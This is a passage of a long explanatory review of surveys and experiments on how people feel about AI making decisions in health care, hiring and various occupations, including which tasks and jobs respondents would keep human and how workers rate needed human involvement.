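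People may also see less benefit to themselves in automated claims decisions than in AI translation. Translation could help a patient who would otherwise wait hours for an interpreter, while automating claims decisions mainly cuts the insurer's costs. But some patients would gain from a faster answer, and Pew did not ask separately about approving and refusing claims. A person might be glad to have AI approve a routine claim in seconds and object only to having it refuse one.

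Pew did not ask respondents why they answered as they did, so these explanations are inferences. They could all be true of the same person.

### Income, education and ethnicity

For all eight tasks, people with higher incomes and more education were more open to AI than those with the lowest incomes and least education. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI, with or without review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care* reports that 43% of the higher-income group were comfortable with their own doctor using AI, compared with 22% of the lower-income group.

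Pew's *Appendix* (Pasquini, 2026) gives these figures for other groups:

| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 54% |
| Women | 24% | 65% |
| Asian adults | 39% | 54% |
| White adults | 31% | 59% |
| Black adults | 30% | 57% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 64% |
| Postgraduate degree | 41% | 53% |
| College degree | 34% | 59% |

More than half of every group in the table felt uncomfortable, so these characteristics affect how common discomfort is without reversing the majority view.

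The income gap may reflect what people expect AI to do to their own care. Among upper-income adults, 55% thought AI would improve patients' health and 26% thought AI would worsen it. Among lower-income adults, 25% expected better health and 41% expected worse. Someone who can easily see a doctor may see AI as an addition to the doctor, while someone who struggles to get an appointment may suspect that AI will be all they are offered. Pew did not test this explanation. Income and education are also correlated, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

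Experience with AI may account for part of the education gap. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford-led national survey in which 46.3% of college graduates favoured doctors using AI to generate second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. College graduates were also about twice as likely as high school graduates to have used AI for healthcare. Of respondents who had used it, 36.6% had a lot or a great deal of trust in AI to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. But people who already trust AI are more likely to try it, so this doesn't show that using it builds trust.

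The largest ethnic difference in Pew's published figures concerns insurance claims. Among Asian adults, 65% were open to AI having some role in these decisions, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. Asian adults were also more comfortable than White adults with their own doctor using AI, but by only 8 points rather than 25. Pew's Asian sample represents only English speakers, which may make it unusually well educated.

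Black and White respondents answered both questions almost the same way. But since 2022, the share who expect AI to worsen patients' health has risen 12 points among Black adults and 11 among Hispanic adults. Adults under 30 have also become more pessimistic.

### Is openness to medical AI falling?

In a January 2026 poll commissioned by Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, 42% of Americans were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024 (HealthDay, 2026). The share who believed that AI can make healthcare more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%.

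The 2026 poll had 1,007 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. If the 2024 poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between them is:

√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points

A fall of 10 points is about twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who answered. Ravi Tripathi, the medical center's chief informatics officer, attributed it to a normal hype cycle, in which people expect too much of a new technology and then learn its limits. He expects openness to rise again within two to five years. Yet 51% of the same respondents had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, so many people who consult AI themselves may not want it in their doctor's office.

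Other polls don't show the same decline. Vaidya reports that Gallup found patients becoming more comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions. In Pew's surveys, discomfort has not changed. IT-Online reports that in an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 US adults, 60% felt uncomfortable with their provider relying on AI and 39% felt comfortable. In 2026, 60% felt uncomfortable, 30% felt comfortable and 10% were unsure. The earlier answers add up to 99%, which suggests that the earlier survey had no "not sure" option. Some of the apparent fall in comfort could therefore come from people who would once have picked "comfortable" because they couldn't say they were unsure.

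Many people also have no firm view. In the Stanford-led survey, nearly a third of respondents were neutral about their provider using AI, and 44% were neutral about AI second opinions. This makes poll results more sensitive to wording, so a poll that mentions a doctor's override can easily get a different result from one that asks only whether AI should be "part of" someone's care. The Ohio State comparison is good evidence that general enthusiasm fell between 2024 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that people became less willing to accept AI under a doctor's control.

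### The fear of being treated as an average patient

Pew found that 47% of respondents expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and their doctors, while 10% expected an improvement. A doctor who knows a patient may remember that she lives alone or that a common painkiller makes her dizzy. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) proposed in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that people resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook such details, a concern they called *uniqueness neglect*.

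In one experiment, researchers offered more than 200 business students a free assessment of their stress levels. Everyone read that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. Of the students offered a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with about a quarter of those offered a computer. Because the students were responding to a real offer, this is better evidence than most survey answers, though little was at stake.

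In further experiments, people compared two providers that differed in accuracy. They generally preferred the more accurate one, but less strongly when it was a machine and the other was human than when both were human.

These results don't show why people resisted medical AI, so the researchers tested conditions in which uniqueness neglect, the worry that AI will overlook what is distinctive about a patient, should matter more or less. People who saw themselves as more different from others were more resistant. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision, and when the patient was someone other than the participant. The last result is the strongest evidence for uniqueness neglect, because people who simply thought the AI was bad at medicine should also have resisted its use on others.

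This explanation fits Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment less well. Participants were choosing for a boy they had never met, so fears about their own peculiarities can't explain why only 7% chose the computer when it was exactly as accurate as the doctor. When a child might die, people may have other reasons to want a human to decide, such as having someone to hold responsible.

Uniqueness neglect is also mostly an objection about performance. A patient with three chronic illnesses may reasonably worry about a system that learned mainly from people with one. If the system were shown to handle cases like hers, the worry should fade, much as it did when the researchers described the care as personalised. But they only described it that way, and a hospital could do the same for a system that personalises very little.

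*Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people are also reluctant to use medical algorithms because they feel they understand a doctor's reasoning better. Much of that feeling is an illusion, since most patients can't say how a dermatologist tells a harmless mole from a cancer and don't notice this until asked to explain it. Brief explanations of how an algorithm reaches its decisions made people more willing to use one.

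The other study casts doubt on whether a doctor's involvement removes the resistance. For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde had 2,280 people read medical advice that supposedly came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with AI. The advice was identical, but people rated it less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. They were also less willing to follow it.

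This seems to contradict Bigman and Gray's finding that twice as many people chose a doctor advised by HealthComp as chose the doctor alone. The difference may come from how the options were presented. People who see "doctor" and "doctor with AI" side by side can think of the AI as a bonus, while people who see only advice labelled "doctor with AI" may wonder how much of it the doctor wrote. Patients are usually in the second situation, and 53% of US adults told Pew they can do little or nothing to influence whether their doctor uses AI, according to Healthcare Dive.

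### Deciding about one's own death

Advance care planning means setting out what treatment a person would want if illness left them unable to speak for themselves. The right answer depends on the patient's own values, so an AI that ignored those values would be useless. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), researchers in Singapore built an agent meant to learn them.

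They recruited 15 people aged 40 or over, using posters aimed at those with personal or family experience of life-limiting illness. Thirteen had seen close family or friends go through such an illness, and six had experienced one themselves. In four workshops, participants trained the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, to act as their proxy and decide whether doctors should attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. They worked through five scenarios:

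- a sudden but treatable illness, such as an infection;
- incurable cancer, with one or two years to live and fairly good health for now;
- being bedbound after chemotherapy, with little quality of life;
- a long stay in a nursing home, with worries about the cost and the burden of care;
- a few weeks to live and reduced consciousness, with relatives who disagree about what to do.

Participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time, or in 65 of 75 decisions if everyone completed all five scenarios. Sim and colleagues cite evidence that human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, so the agent appears to do better than a relative.

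The comparison favors the agent, though, because participants entered their preferences on one screen and went through the scenario on the next, whereas a daughter may have to rely on a conversation from ten years ago. Some agreement would also occur by chance. If a participant and an agent each independently declined resuscitation 70% of the time, they would agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases even if the agent knew nothing about the person. A disagreement could mean that someone dies who wanted doctors to try to save them, or that doctors try to revive someone who wanted to be left in peace.

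Participants who agreed with the agent did not necessarily want it to decide. Some imagined using it to explore their wishes or learn about the choices ahead. Others wanted it to defend their wishes when relatives quarrelled, or to act as a proxy whose decisions needed human approval. Sim and colleagues think the most promising role is an advocate that gets to know a person over time and speaks for them in discussions about their care.

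That is a larger role than most people would give HealthComp. One reason may be that the patient in these scenarios can no longer decide, so the agent would replace a proxy rather than the patient's own judgement. Another may be that it would apply values the patient had taught it. The study had 15 volunteers, most of them well educated, so it can't show how common such views are, but it shows that some people will consider letting a machine contribute to a decision about their own death.

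In Singapore, even an agent with full proxy authority would not have had the final call, because doctors must consider the patient's best interests and are not legally required to follow a proxy's instructions about resuscitation. For the six of the 15 participants who could not name anyone they trusted to act for them, the person approving the agent's decision might be a doctor or public guardian who had never spoken with them.

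## Occupations people would keep human even if AI did better

Most surveys ask about machines that respondents have never used, so a refusal may only reflect doubts about today's AI. *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper by Friis and Riley, tried to separate such doubts from lasting objections by asking first about today's AI and then about an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply. The share of occupations that most people would automate rose from 30% to 58%, but about 12% of occupations remained off limits on moral grounds.

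### Two rounds of questions and a repugnance scale

In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant saw the titles and standard descriptions of ten occupations, drawn at random from the 940 and taken from O*NET, a US database of occupations. For each occupation, participants first answered questions that began "Given current capabilities" about whether AI should assist workers with the job's core tasks (augmentation) or fully take them over (automation). They then rated their support again for the imagined AI. Automation is closer to delegation, although a person could still supervise an AI that does all the core tasks.

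Participants also responded to seven statements about whether using AI in the occupation is wrong in itself. One was that the job should stay closed to machines "no matter how advanced AI becomes". Another was about feeling betrayed after learning that AI was doing the job. The average of the seven answers gave a repugnance score from 1 to 7.

An occupation counted as supported for automation if a majority of the people who rated it were in favour. For repugnance, Friis and Riley calculated each occupation's average score and a 95% confidence interval, which shows how far the average might be off because only some people rated it. They then sorted the occupations by where that interval fell:

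- morally repugnant, if the whole interval was above 4, the neutral midpoint;
- morally permissible, if the whole interval was below 4;
- morally ambivalent, if the interval included 4.

With only about 25 ratings per occupation, the result for any one occupation is imprecise. If 13 of 25 people support automating a job, it counts as having majority support, but the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

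The number of raters also affects how many occupations count as repugnant. Suppose individual scores for a job have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 25 raters, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × 1.5 ÷ √25 ≈ 0.59 on each side of the average, so a job averaging 4.5 counts as ambivalent. With 100 raters, it extends only 0.29, and the same job counts as repugnant. A survey with more raters per occupation would therefore probably classify more than 12% of occupations as repugnant, even if opinions stayed the same.

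### How much of the resistance is about performance

There was majority support in 30.0% of the 940 occupations (about 282) with today's AI and 58.3% (about 548) with the imagined one. Riley concludes that resistance comes mainly from doubts about feasibility, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*. The Harvard Business School AI Institute quotes the paper as suggesting that "most resistance is contingent on perceived capability".

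That claim is stronger than the figures justify. With today's AI, 70.0% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. With an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply, a further 28.3% of all occupations gained majority support. That is about 40% of the occupations that had lacked it, and the other 60% still did.

The claim holds only if the occupations people find morally repugnant to automate are the only ones they object to automating on principle. Assuming that none of these has majority support for automation, about 30% of all occupations have neither majority support for automation nor a clear moral objection to it.

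Press accounts do not clearly define this middle group. Poznań University of Economics and Business's *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* calls 42% of occupations ambivalent, while Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) reports that respondents resisted automating them. The 42% is 100% minus 58%, so it probably includes most or all of the 12% of occupations that people found repugnant to automate.

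People may oppose automating an occupation in the middle group because they doubt that the AI they are asked to imagine could exist, or because they worry about the people who would lose their jobs. In Mun and colleagues' study, the most common conditions for accepting AI in a job concerned its effects on society, including lost work. Cheaper AI makes that worry worse. No improvement in performance would remove an objection based on job losses, but that objection has little to do with whether the job itself needs a human.

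The Harvard institute uses the term "moral friction zones" for occupations where AI is capable of the work but people object on moral grounds, such as school psychologists and fraud examiners. It uses "latent zones" for occupations where people would accept more automation than AI can yet deliver, such as cashiers and conveyor operators.

Counting majorities also hides how many people changed their minds. A job that moves from 49% to 51% support counts as a conversion, but one that moves from 10% to 45% doesn't.

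Support for AI as an aid was almost universal, at about 94% with today's AI and 96% with the imagined AI. Poznań University of Economics and Business describes these figures as shares of respondents, but they are probably shares of occupations, like the study's other headline figures. If so, only 4% of occupations lack majority support for assistance from the imagined AI, so at least two thirds of the 12% that people find repugnant to automate must have that support. Many people who would not accept an AI priest would apparently let a priest use AI.

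### What clergy and athletes have in common

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* lists the scores of ten occupations from the two ends of the scale:

| High repugnance | Score (1–7) | Low repugnance | Score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
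| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Empathy is an obvious explanation for keeping clergy, childcare workers and therapists human. It also fits funeral directors and perhaps hearing officers, since someone appealing against the loss of a benefit may want a person to listen. But it can't explain athletes, because people don't watch them for their empathy. Low scores don't simply mark easy work, since biostatistics scored low and takes years of training.

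For athletes, being human is part of the job. A machine that threw a javelin farther than any person would not win the competition, because the event is meant to show what people can do. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek and his interviewer, Cardiff Garcia, discuss chess as a similar case. Computers can beat every human player, yet people still watch humans play and object when one player accuses another of hiding a device.

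Ozimek's main example is the player piano. It has been around since the 1890s, but many hotels and restaurants still hire a pianist. He also points out that a painting loses most of its value once someone proves it a counterfeit, even if hardly anyone could tell it from the original. This may be why artists are also on the protected list. Riley similarly argues that art can be valuable because *someone* created it.

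The occupations people would keep human seem to be those where they care who does the work as well as how it turns out. Some parents want a human caregiver who is fond of their child, and some believers want a human to lead their prayers. The reason is sometimes empathy, but for athletes it is achievement and for painters it is authorship. For hearing officers, people may want a human to answer for the decision.

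This makes the repugnance score harder to interpret. A fan who learned that a champion sprinter was a robot would feel betrayed, and might well agree that sprinting should stay off limits to machines. But she might see nothing immoral in a separate race for robots. Her high score would reflect a belief that a robot can't do an athlete's job, rather than a moral objection to robots running.

In practice, people do not always prefer creative work by humans. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, had people design small computer games with an AI coding agent and had others bid up to a dollar to play them in place of a plain version. In the first of their three studies, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games an AI had designed on its own and 37 cents for games with a human designer. Labelling the games by designer made no detectable difference. Across the studies,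 buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games than for human-designed ones when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did.

A one-minute game by a stranger is very different from a painting by an artist with a following, and Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the result extends to music or books. Still, the result suggests that buyers don't value a human maker in every kind of creative work. They may do so only when they know something about the person or are watching the performance.

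Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ White and female workers. They warn that protecting these jobs from automation could reinforce economic and racial inequality, though it could also partly reduce inequality between men and women.

### Can people imagine a better machine?

The second round of questions works only if people can believe in the imagined AI. Anyone who can't may refuse it for the same reasons as before.

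Conlon and Schwardmann provide some evidence that people underestimate AI until they see its work. Before watching the AI design a game, amateurs predicted that its games would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals in creative industries predicted 17 cents less. They were wrong, even though they were paid for accurate predictions and had already spent time building games with an AI agent. After reading a short paragraph containing the AI's idea, they expected its game to fetch more than theirs.

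The designers may have made that error partly because they were overconfident in their own designs. They also had to guess how good the AI was, whereas Friis and Riley told people to assume it was better. But people may not change their answers much if they find that assumption implausible.

An experiment by Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson suggests that information about performance doesn't fully displace people's earlier beliefs. According to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI*, 9,000 participants chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for loans or for releasing defendants before trial. Even after controlling for performance, participants favoured humans by 4.3 percentage points for loans and 7.6 for pretrial release. In the pretrial cases, 56% of those who believed algorithms generally do better chose the algorithm, while 63% of those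 who believed humans do better chose the human. The article concludes that preferences follow beliefs about competence. The reverse is also possible, since people who dislike algorithms may be more inclined to believe they perform badly.

People can also accept that a machine is good on average and still doubt that it would be good for them. *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, by Purcell and Bonnefon, reports four experiments on AI that rates people's moral character. Acceptance depended on how good people expected the ratings to be, but, as the title indicates, a sense of being special distorted those expectations. Telling people who feel special that an AI outperforms humans may not reassure them.

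These problems would make Friis and Riley underestimate how far people would accept a better machine. Other features of the survey could make them overestimate it. Asking the same person again about a better and cheaper AI encourages a more favourable answer. Randomly assigning each participant to only one of the two scenarios would have avoided this. The imagined AI also improves quality and price together, so the survey can't show which improvement changed people's answers. It is also easy to approve of automation while nobody has lost a job to it, and Allwork.Space reports that the researchers warn attitudes may change once automation affects people directly.

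Friis and Riley's separate repugnance scale makes their findings less dependent on the imagined scenario, but respondents still have to imagine far better AI to judge its statement about "no matter how advanced AI becomes." *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* has a similar limitation. Most of its participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. They were predicting their own future opinions, which they might revise after using AI that helped them.

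The same work found that a single underlying moral attitude best explained people's views of four quite different uses of AI. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's scores, which range from 2.17 for file clerks to 5.91 for clergy. Some people may object more than others to AI in every job, even though nearly everyone objects more to an AI priest than to an AI file clerk.

### Changing the error rate instead

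Researchers can vary a machine's performance in small, believable steps instead of asking people to imagine a superior machine. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) did this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, where 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. In some systems the AI decided alone, and in others a human decided after the AI had made suggestions or screened the applicants. The researchers varied the share of qualified applicants that each system wrongly rejected regardless of whether a human was involved, so systems with a human were no more accurate on average than those without.

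Having a human decide raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system by 27.2 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, which is about the same. If applicants wanted a human only to catch mistakes, the human should have mattered most when the system made the most mistakes. The results show no such pattern:

| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Advantage of a human decision |
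|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5 points |
| 20% | 28.9 points |
| 30% | 23.9 points |

This suggests that better performance would not remove the objection, and it is better evidence than an answer about an imagined machine. It also fits Bigman and Gray's finding that people still preferred the doctor after HealthComp had saved the boy. But a system that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten is still far from perfect, and participants did not learn how often a human recruiter working alone would make the same mistake. The experiment also cannot show why the human mattered. Wang and colleagues suggest that concern for dignity or distrust of unaccountable systems could produce the same pattern.

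The two surveys also measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to choose between systems, so any preference for the human counted, while Friis and Riley asked participants only whether they supported automation. Someone could support automating a recruiter's job and still choose a human recruiter over a machine, so majority support for automating 58% of occupations does not mean people would prefer a machine in all of them.

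### Decisions inside an occupation

Friis and Riley's participants gave one set of ratings for the whole job of childcare worker, which includes comforting a crying toddler, deciding whether a rash justifies calling the parents, and filling in the attendance register. The score of 5.86 probably reflects the comforting much more than the register, but the survey can't separate them.

Downes and her colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they did and did not give to generative AI, and why. People would delegate some parts of their jobs but not others. One academic would use it to get key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Someone in marketing would let it extend an existing promotional image but not create an entire show poster. Downes and her colleagues argue that task ratings therefore matter,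 although they are harder to collect on a large scale. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers rated 844 separate tasks.

The share of *decisions* that people would keep human could be higher or lower than the 12% found by asking about whole occupations. People who want human clergy might let AI arrange the parish calendar, and people who would automate a file clerk's job might object to an AI deciding which records to destroy.

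Question wording also matters. In Boston University's *Survey*, three out of four respondents did not think it was a good idea for AI to replace people in five occupations, including journalists, hiring managers and trial judges. "Replacing people" suggests unemployment more directly than Friis and Riley's phrase about automating core tasks. Five occupations are also too few to compare with Friis and Riley's 940, particularly when the five include trial judges.

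The practical advice based on Friis and Riley's work divides the tasks within an occupation between people and machines. The Harvard Business School AI Institute recommends keeping people involved in morally sensitive tasks and presenting AI as an aid. Ozimek suggests a similar division for nursing homes, where machines could lift residents out of their chairs and watch for falls, giving staff more time to ask residents whether they are in pain.

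An occupation can survive after machines take over some of its work, as music has. Cinemas once employed musicians to accompany silent films. A union campaigned against replacing them with "canned music," but the campaign failed and those jobs disappeared. Yet more than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, the most since records began in 1850, according to census data that Ozimek cites.

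## Workers on their own tasks: how profession changes the answer

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks, skipping any they had never done themselves. Another 52 people, all AI researchers or practitioners, also rated the tasks, judging what AI agents could handle.

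Workers rated how much they would want an AI to do each task, assuming it could do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). They had just said whether they enjoyed the task and whether they would worry about being replaced. Even so, the average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, and 2 or lower for only 6.2%.

### The Human Agency Scale

A second question used the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement:

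| Level | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the whole task alone | Booking a flight that a customer has picked |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best | Typing up a doctor's dictated notes |
| H3 | Human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Drafting a contract |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task | Checking whether a bank has followed the rules |
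| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Planning the contents of a magazine |

Each example is an occupation where that level was the most common rating. AI experts most often rated travel agents' tasks H1. For the other levels, workers rated their own tasks. Medical transcriptionists most often chose H2, lawyers H3, financial examiners H4 and editors H5. A single occupation can include tasks at several levels.

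On this scale, workers rated how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", not how much authority they wanted to keep. A financial examiner who thinks an AI could do her job alone should answer H1, even if she would never allow it. Her colleague might happily hand the job over but should still answer H4 if he thinks the AI would fail without him. High ratings may therefore reflect doubts about AI as much as a wish to stay in charge.

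H3 was the level workers chose most often in 47 of the 104 occupations. It is attractive because it is defined as producing better results than either partner could achieve alone. It is also the middle of the scale, which people tend to choose when they are unsure.

### Where workers and AI experts disagree

Shao and colleagues gave each task one level of necessary human involvement based on the workers' votes and another based on the experts'. The two levels matched on 26.9% of tasks, not much more than the 20% expected from two random picks among five levels. Workers chose a higher level than experts on 47.5% of tasks and a lower one on about a quarter.

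Financial examiners most often chose H4 for their tasks, while experts most often chose H1. Lawyers chose H3 for theirs, and experts chose H2. Aerospace engineers chose a lower level than experts did, most often H3 for work that experts placed at H5.

Neither group's ratings are a reliable standard for judging the other's. An AI researcher who reads a one-line description of bank examination may miss most of what makes it difficult, and a bank examiner may not know what AI agents can do. The experts' ratings also describe the AI of early 2025 and are now out of date. This is most obvious for mathematicians, the only other occupation that experts placed mainly at H5.

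Editors were the only occupational group that mainly chose H5, but their views on AI varied. One said they were "resistant to using AI", while another hoped to use it more for proofreading within a couple of months.

Workers also rated how far each task involved physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, specialist expertise, and interpersonal communication or empathy. The tasks they placed at H5 stood out for interpersonal communication, while in the experts' ratings H5 tasks stood out for both communication and expertise. High stakes did not distinguish H5 tasks in the same way for either group. Similarly, Lubars and Tan found that the harm a failure would do barely predicted how much people would delegate.

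### Tasks workers would give up and tasks they would keep

These tasks come from the two ends of the ranking by how much workers wanted automation:

| Wanted most | Score (1–5) | Wanted least | Score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers: scheduling client appointments | 5.00 | Ticket agents: tracing lost baggage | 1.50 |
| Emergency dispatchers: maintaining files | 4.67 | Logistics analysts: asking vendors what materials they have | 1.50 |
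| Payroll clerks: correcting earlier pay errors | 4.60 | Editors: writing stories and articles | 1.60 |
| Online merchants: keeping a customer database | 4.50 | Librarians: cataloguing books and films | 1.67 |

The tasks on the left are mostly record-keeping. Those on the right are harder to explain by empathy, ambiguity or danger. A passenger with a lost suitcase may want sympathy, but cataloguing follows detailed rules and rarely hurts anyone.

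Individual scores in this ranking deserve little confidence, however. Each task had only about seven ratings, judging by the number of ratings per worker, and workers with the same job often disagreed. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between tasks accounted for a variance of 0.066, while 1.254 remained unexplained by either the task or the workers' backgrounds and attitudes. With seven ratings per task, the share of the spread in average scores that reflects real differences between tasks is roughly:

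0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254 ÷ 7) ≈ 0.27

Much of the difference between tasks' average scores is due to chance in who answered. If the typical task scores about 3, a task that scored 1.6 would probably score about 2.6 with many more raters. Differences between tasks explained 5% of the variance in individual answers, close to the very low agreement that Lubars and Tan found when people imagined doing tasks themselves.

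Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks, selected because workers agreed with one another about them and their averages were far from the overall mean. The figure rose to about 40%, but selecting tasks this way was bound to raise it.

Patterns across several tasks are more trustworthy. Eight of the 20 tasks that workers least wanted to automate belong to editors and graphic designers. Across arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks. An art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but ruled out "content creation". Another worker would use AI for research but wanted to create the designs personally.

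### Distrust, fear for the job, enjoyment and human contact

The survey had a checklist of reasons for wanting automation but none for refusing it, so the evidence on refusal comes mainly from recorded answers to the question "How do you envision using AI in your daily work?" The researchers sorted these answers with a language model. In their answers, 28.0% of workers expressed fear, concern or other negative feelings. Of these, 45.0% distrusted AI's accuracy or ability (about 13% of all workers), 23.0% feared losing their job (about 6%), and 16.3% said that AI lacks human qualities (about 5%).

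These are probably underestimates, because the question invited people to describe uses for AI rather than objections to it. *Application of artificial intelligence in nursing practice* reports interviews with 25 Jordanian nurses that covered AI's challenges as well as its benefits, and 12 of the nurses were worried about job displacement. The difference between 6% and 12 out of 25 may come from the questions rather than from greater fear for their jobs among nurses or Jordanians.

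As a separate check, the ratings show that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they feared automation would replace them (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, though noise in the task averages would make them look weaker than they are.

Enjoyment of a task, unlike distrust of AI or fear of losing a job, has little to do with how well the AI performs. An editor who likes writing has a reason to keep doing it even if the AI writes better. It is harder to tell whether the wish for human contact depends on the AI's performance, because the researchers' category also included creative control and keeping a say in decisions.

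An experiment with managers gives better evidence that worries about jobs can cause reluctance. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 US and British managers to watch one of three two-minute videos, which covered AI's effects on jobs, its productivity benefits, or general facts about AI companies. The jobs video reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it had weaker intentions than the average manager who saw the general facts. The productivity video made no detectable difference on average, perhaps because most managers already thought well of AI.

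Staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, among the managers who watched the video about jobs, so they were not planning to hire more people instead of adopting AI. Merritt and colleagues asked about adopting AI in general, so their experiment can't show which decisions managers would keep for themselves, or whether managers were worried about their own jobs or their staff's.

### Workers and AI developers

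*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared what workers want from AI with what developers intend to build. In the study, 202 workers and 197 developers rated 12 traits of an AI system that would help with particular tasks, drawn from a sample of 171.

Workers and developers differed most over whether AI should be straightforward, as workers wanted, or polite, as developers wanted. The gap averaged 1.6 points on a five-point scale across the 16 sectors where the groups clearly differed. Workers also wanted more tolerant systems, while developers leaned towards strict ones, particularly for education and social services. A teacher may want to accept late coursework from a student with a good excuse, and strict software can prevent that. As applicants and tenants, people also complained about inflexibility, but here the complaint comes from the person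 who would have to enforce the rule. The two groups largely agreed that AI should be open to challenge.

Most of the comparison relies on GPT-4o, which simulated workers and developers to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The main gaps also appeared in human answers on the original 171 tasks. "Developer" is a loose term here, since most of the group worked in software, data or IT and the recruitment criteria did not require them to have designed an AI system. The questions about traits assumed that AI would help with the task, so they don't measure refusal.

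Ranjit and colleagues used a patent-based index to identify tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could plausibly do or speed up. Workers rated these tasks higher on happiness and freedom in how to do the work, while less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness and personal contact. If workers also prefer to keep tasks they enjoy, as the correlation in the larger survey suggests, some of the coming disputes may be over pleasant work rather than work that needs empathy. Exposed tasks also seemed more creative, but the human ratings alone did not show that difference.

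### Workers whose AI already has authority

Most surveys ask workers which tasks they would delegate to a machine. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people whose employers had already decided what to delegate.

Six were physicians who used AI that flagged problems on scans or suggested diagnoses. They made the final decision, and overriding the AI was a normal part of their work. They wanted information that would help them check the AI, such as a warning that a scan's quality made a bleed hard to detect.

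Five of the workers were in banking, where an automated system approved or refused loans and they told customers the decision. One said, "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Two others described refusals that seemed to ignore why a customer had gone bankrupt, such as a medical emergency or a natural disaster. The system gave them few ways to add that information.

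The last five had AI that assigned shifts, allocated resources or made recommendations that colleagues expected them to follow. A recruiting director said anyone who disagreed with the AI had to explain why to the team. Two crew members at a chain described regular visits from someone who checked whether they were following the scheduling system. One of them wondered why the same worker was always at the bar, and nobody could say whether there was a good reason.

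Lee and colleagues call the bankers' position accountability-authority asymmetry: a worker has to answer for a decision the AI made. Their interviews also show why a survey can miss important differences. The physician and the recruiting director can both overrule the AI, so both arrangements would count as human review. But the physician overrules it routinely, while the recruiting director needs a very strong reason.

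The study included few people, and each AI role appeared in only one field, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of the profession. Bankers might want better explanations than shift workers do even if the AI had the same authority in both jobs.

### Doctors and nurses

The 844-task survey covered only occupations that mainly involve computers. Ranjit and colleagues found that a similar filter left out some nursing and teaching jobs, so they added such jobs back. For these professions, the best evidence on what people would not delegate to machines comes from studies that each cover one or two professions.

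Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, surveyed 2,708 physicians at 76 Chinese hospitals. About 78% expected to be ready within five years to use AI that prescribes drugs, and only 1.7% could not name a suitable setting to start in. The most popular setting was treatment with standard guidelines (74%), followed by deciding whether to continue an existing prescription (55%). But 44% also chose decisions that depend on many variables. Physicians apparently distinguish complicated cases, where a computer's capacity helps, from cases with no clear rule.

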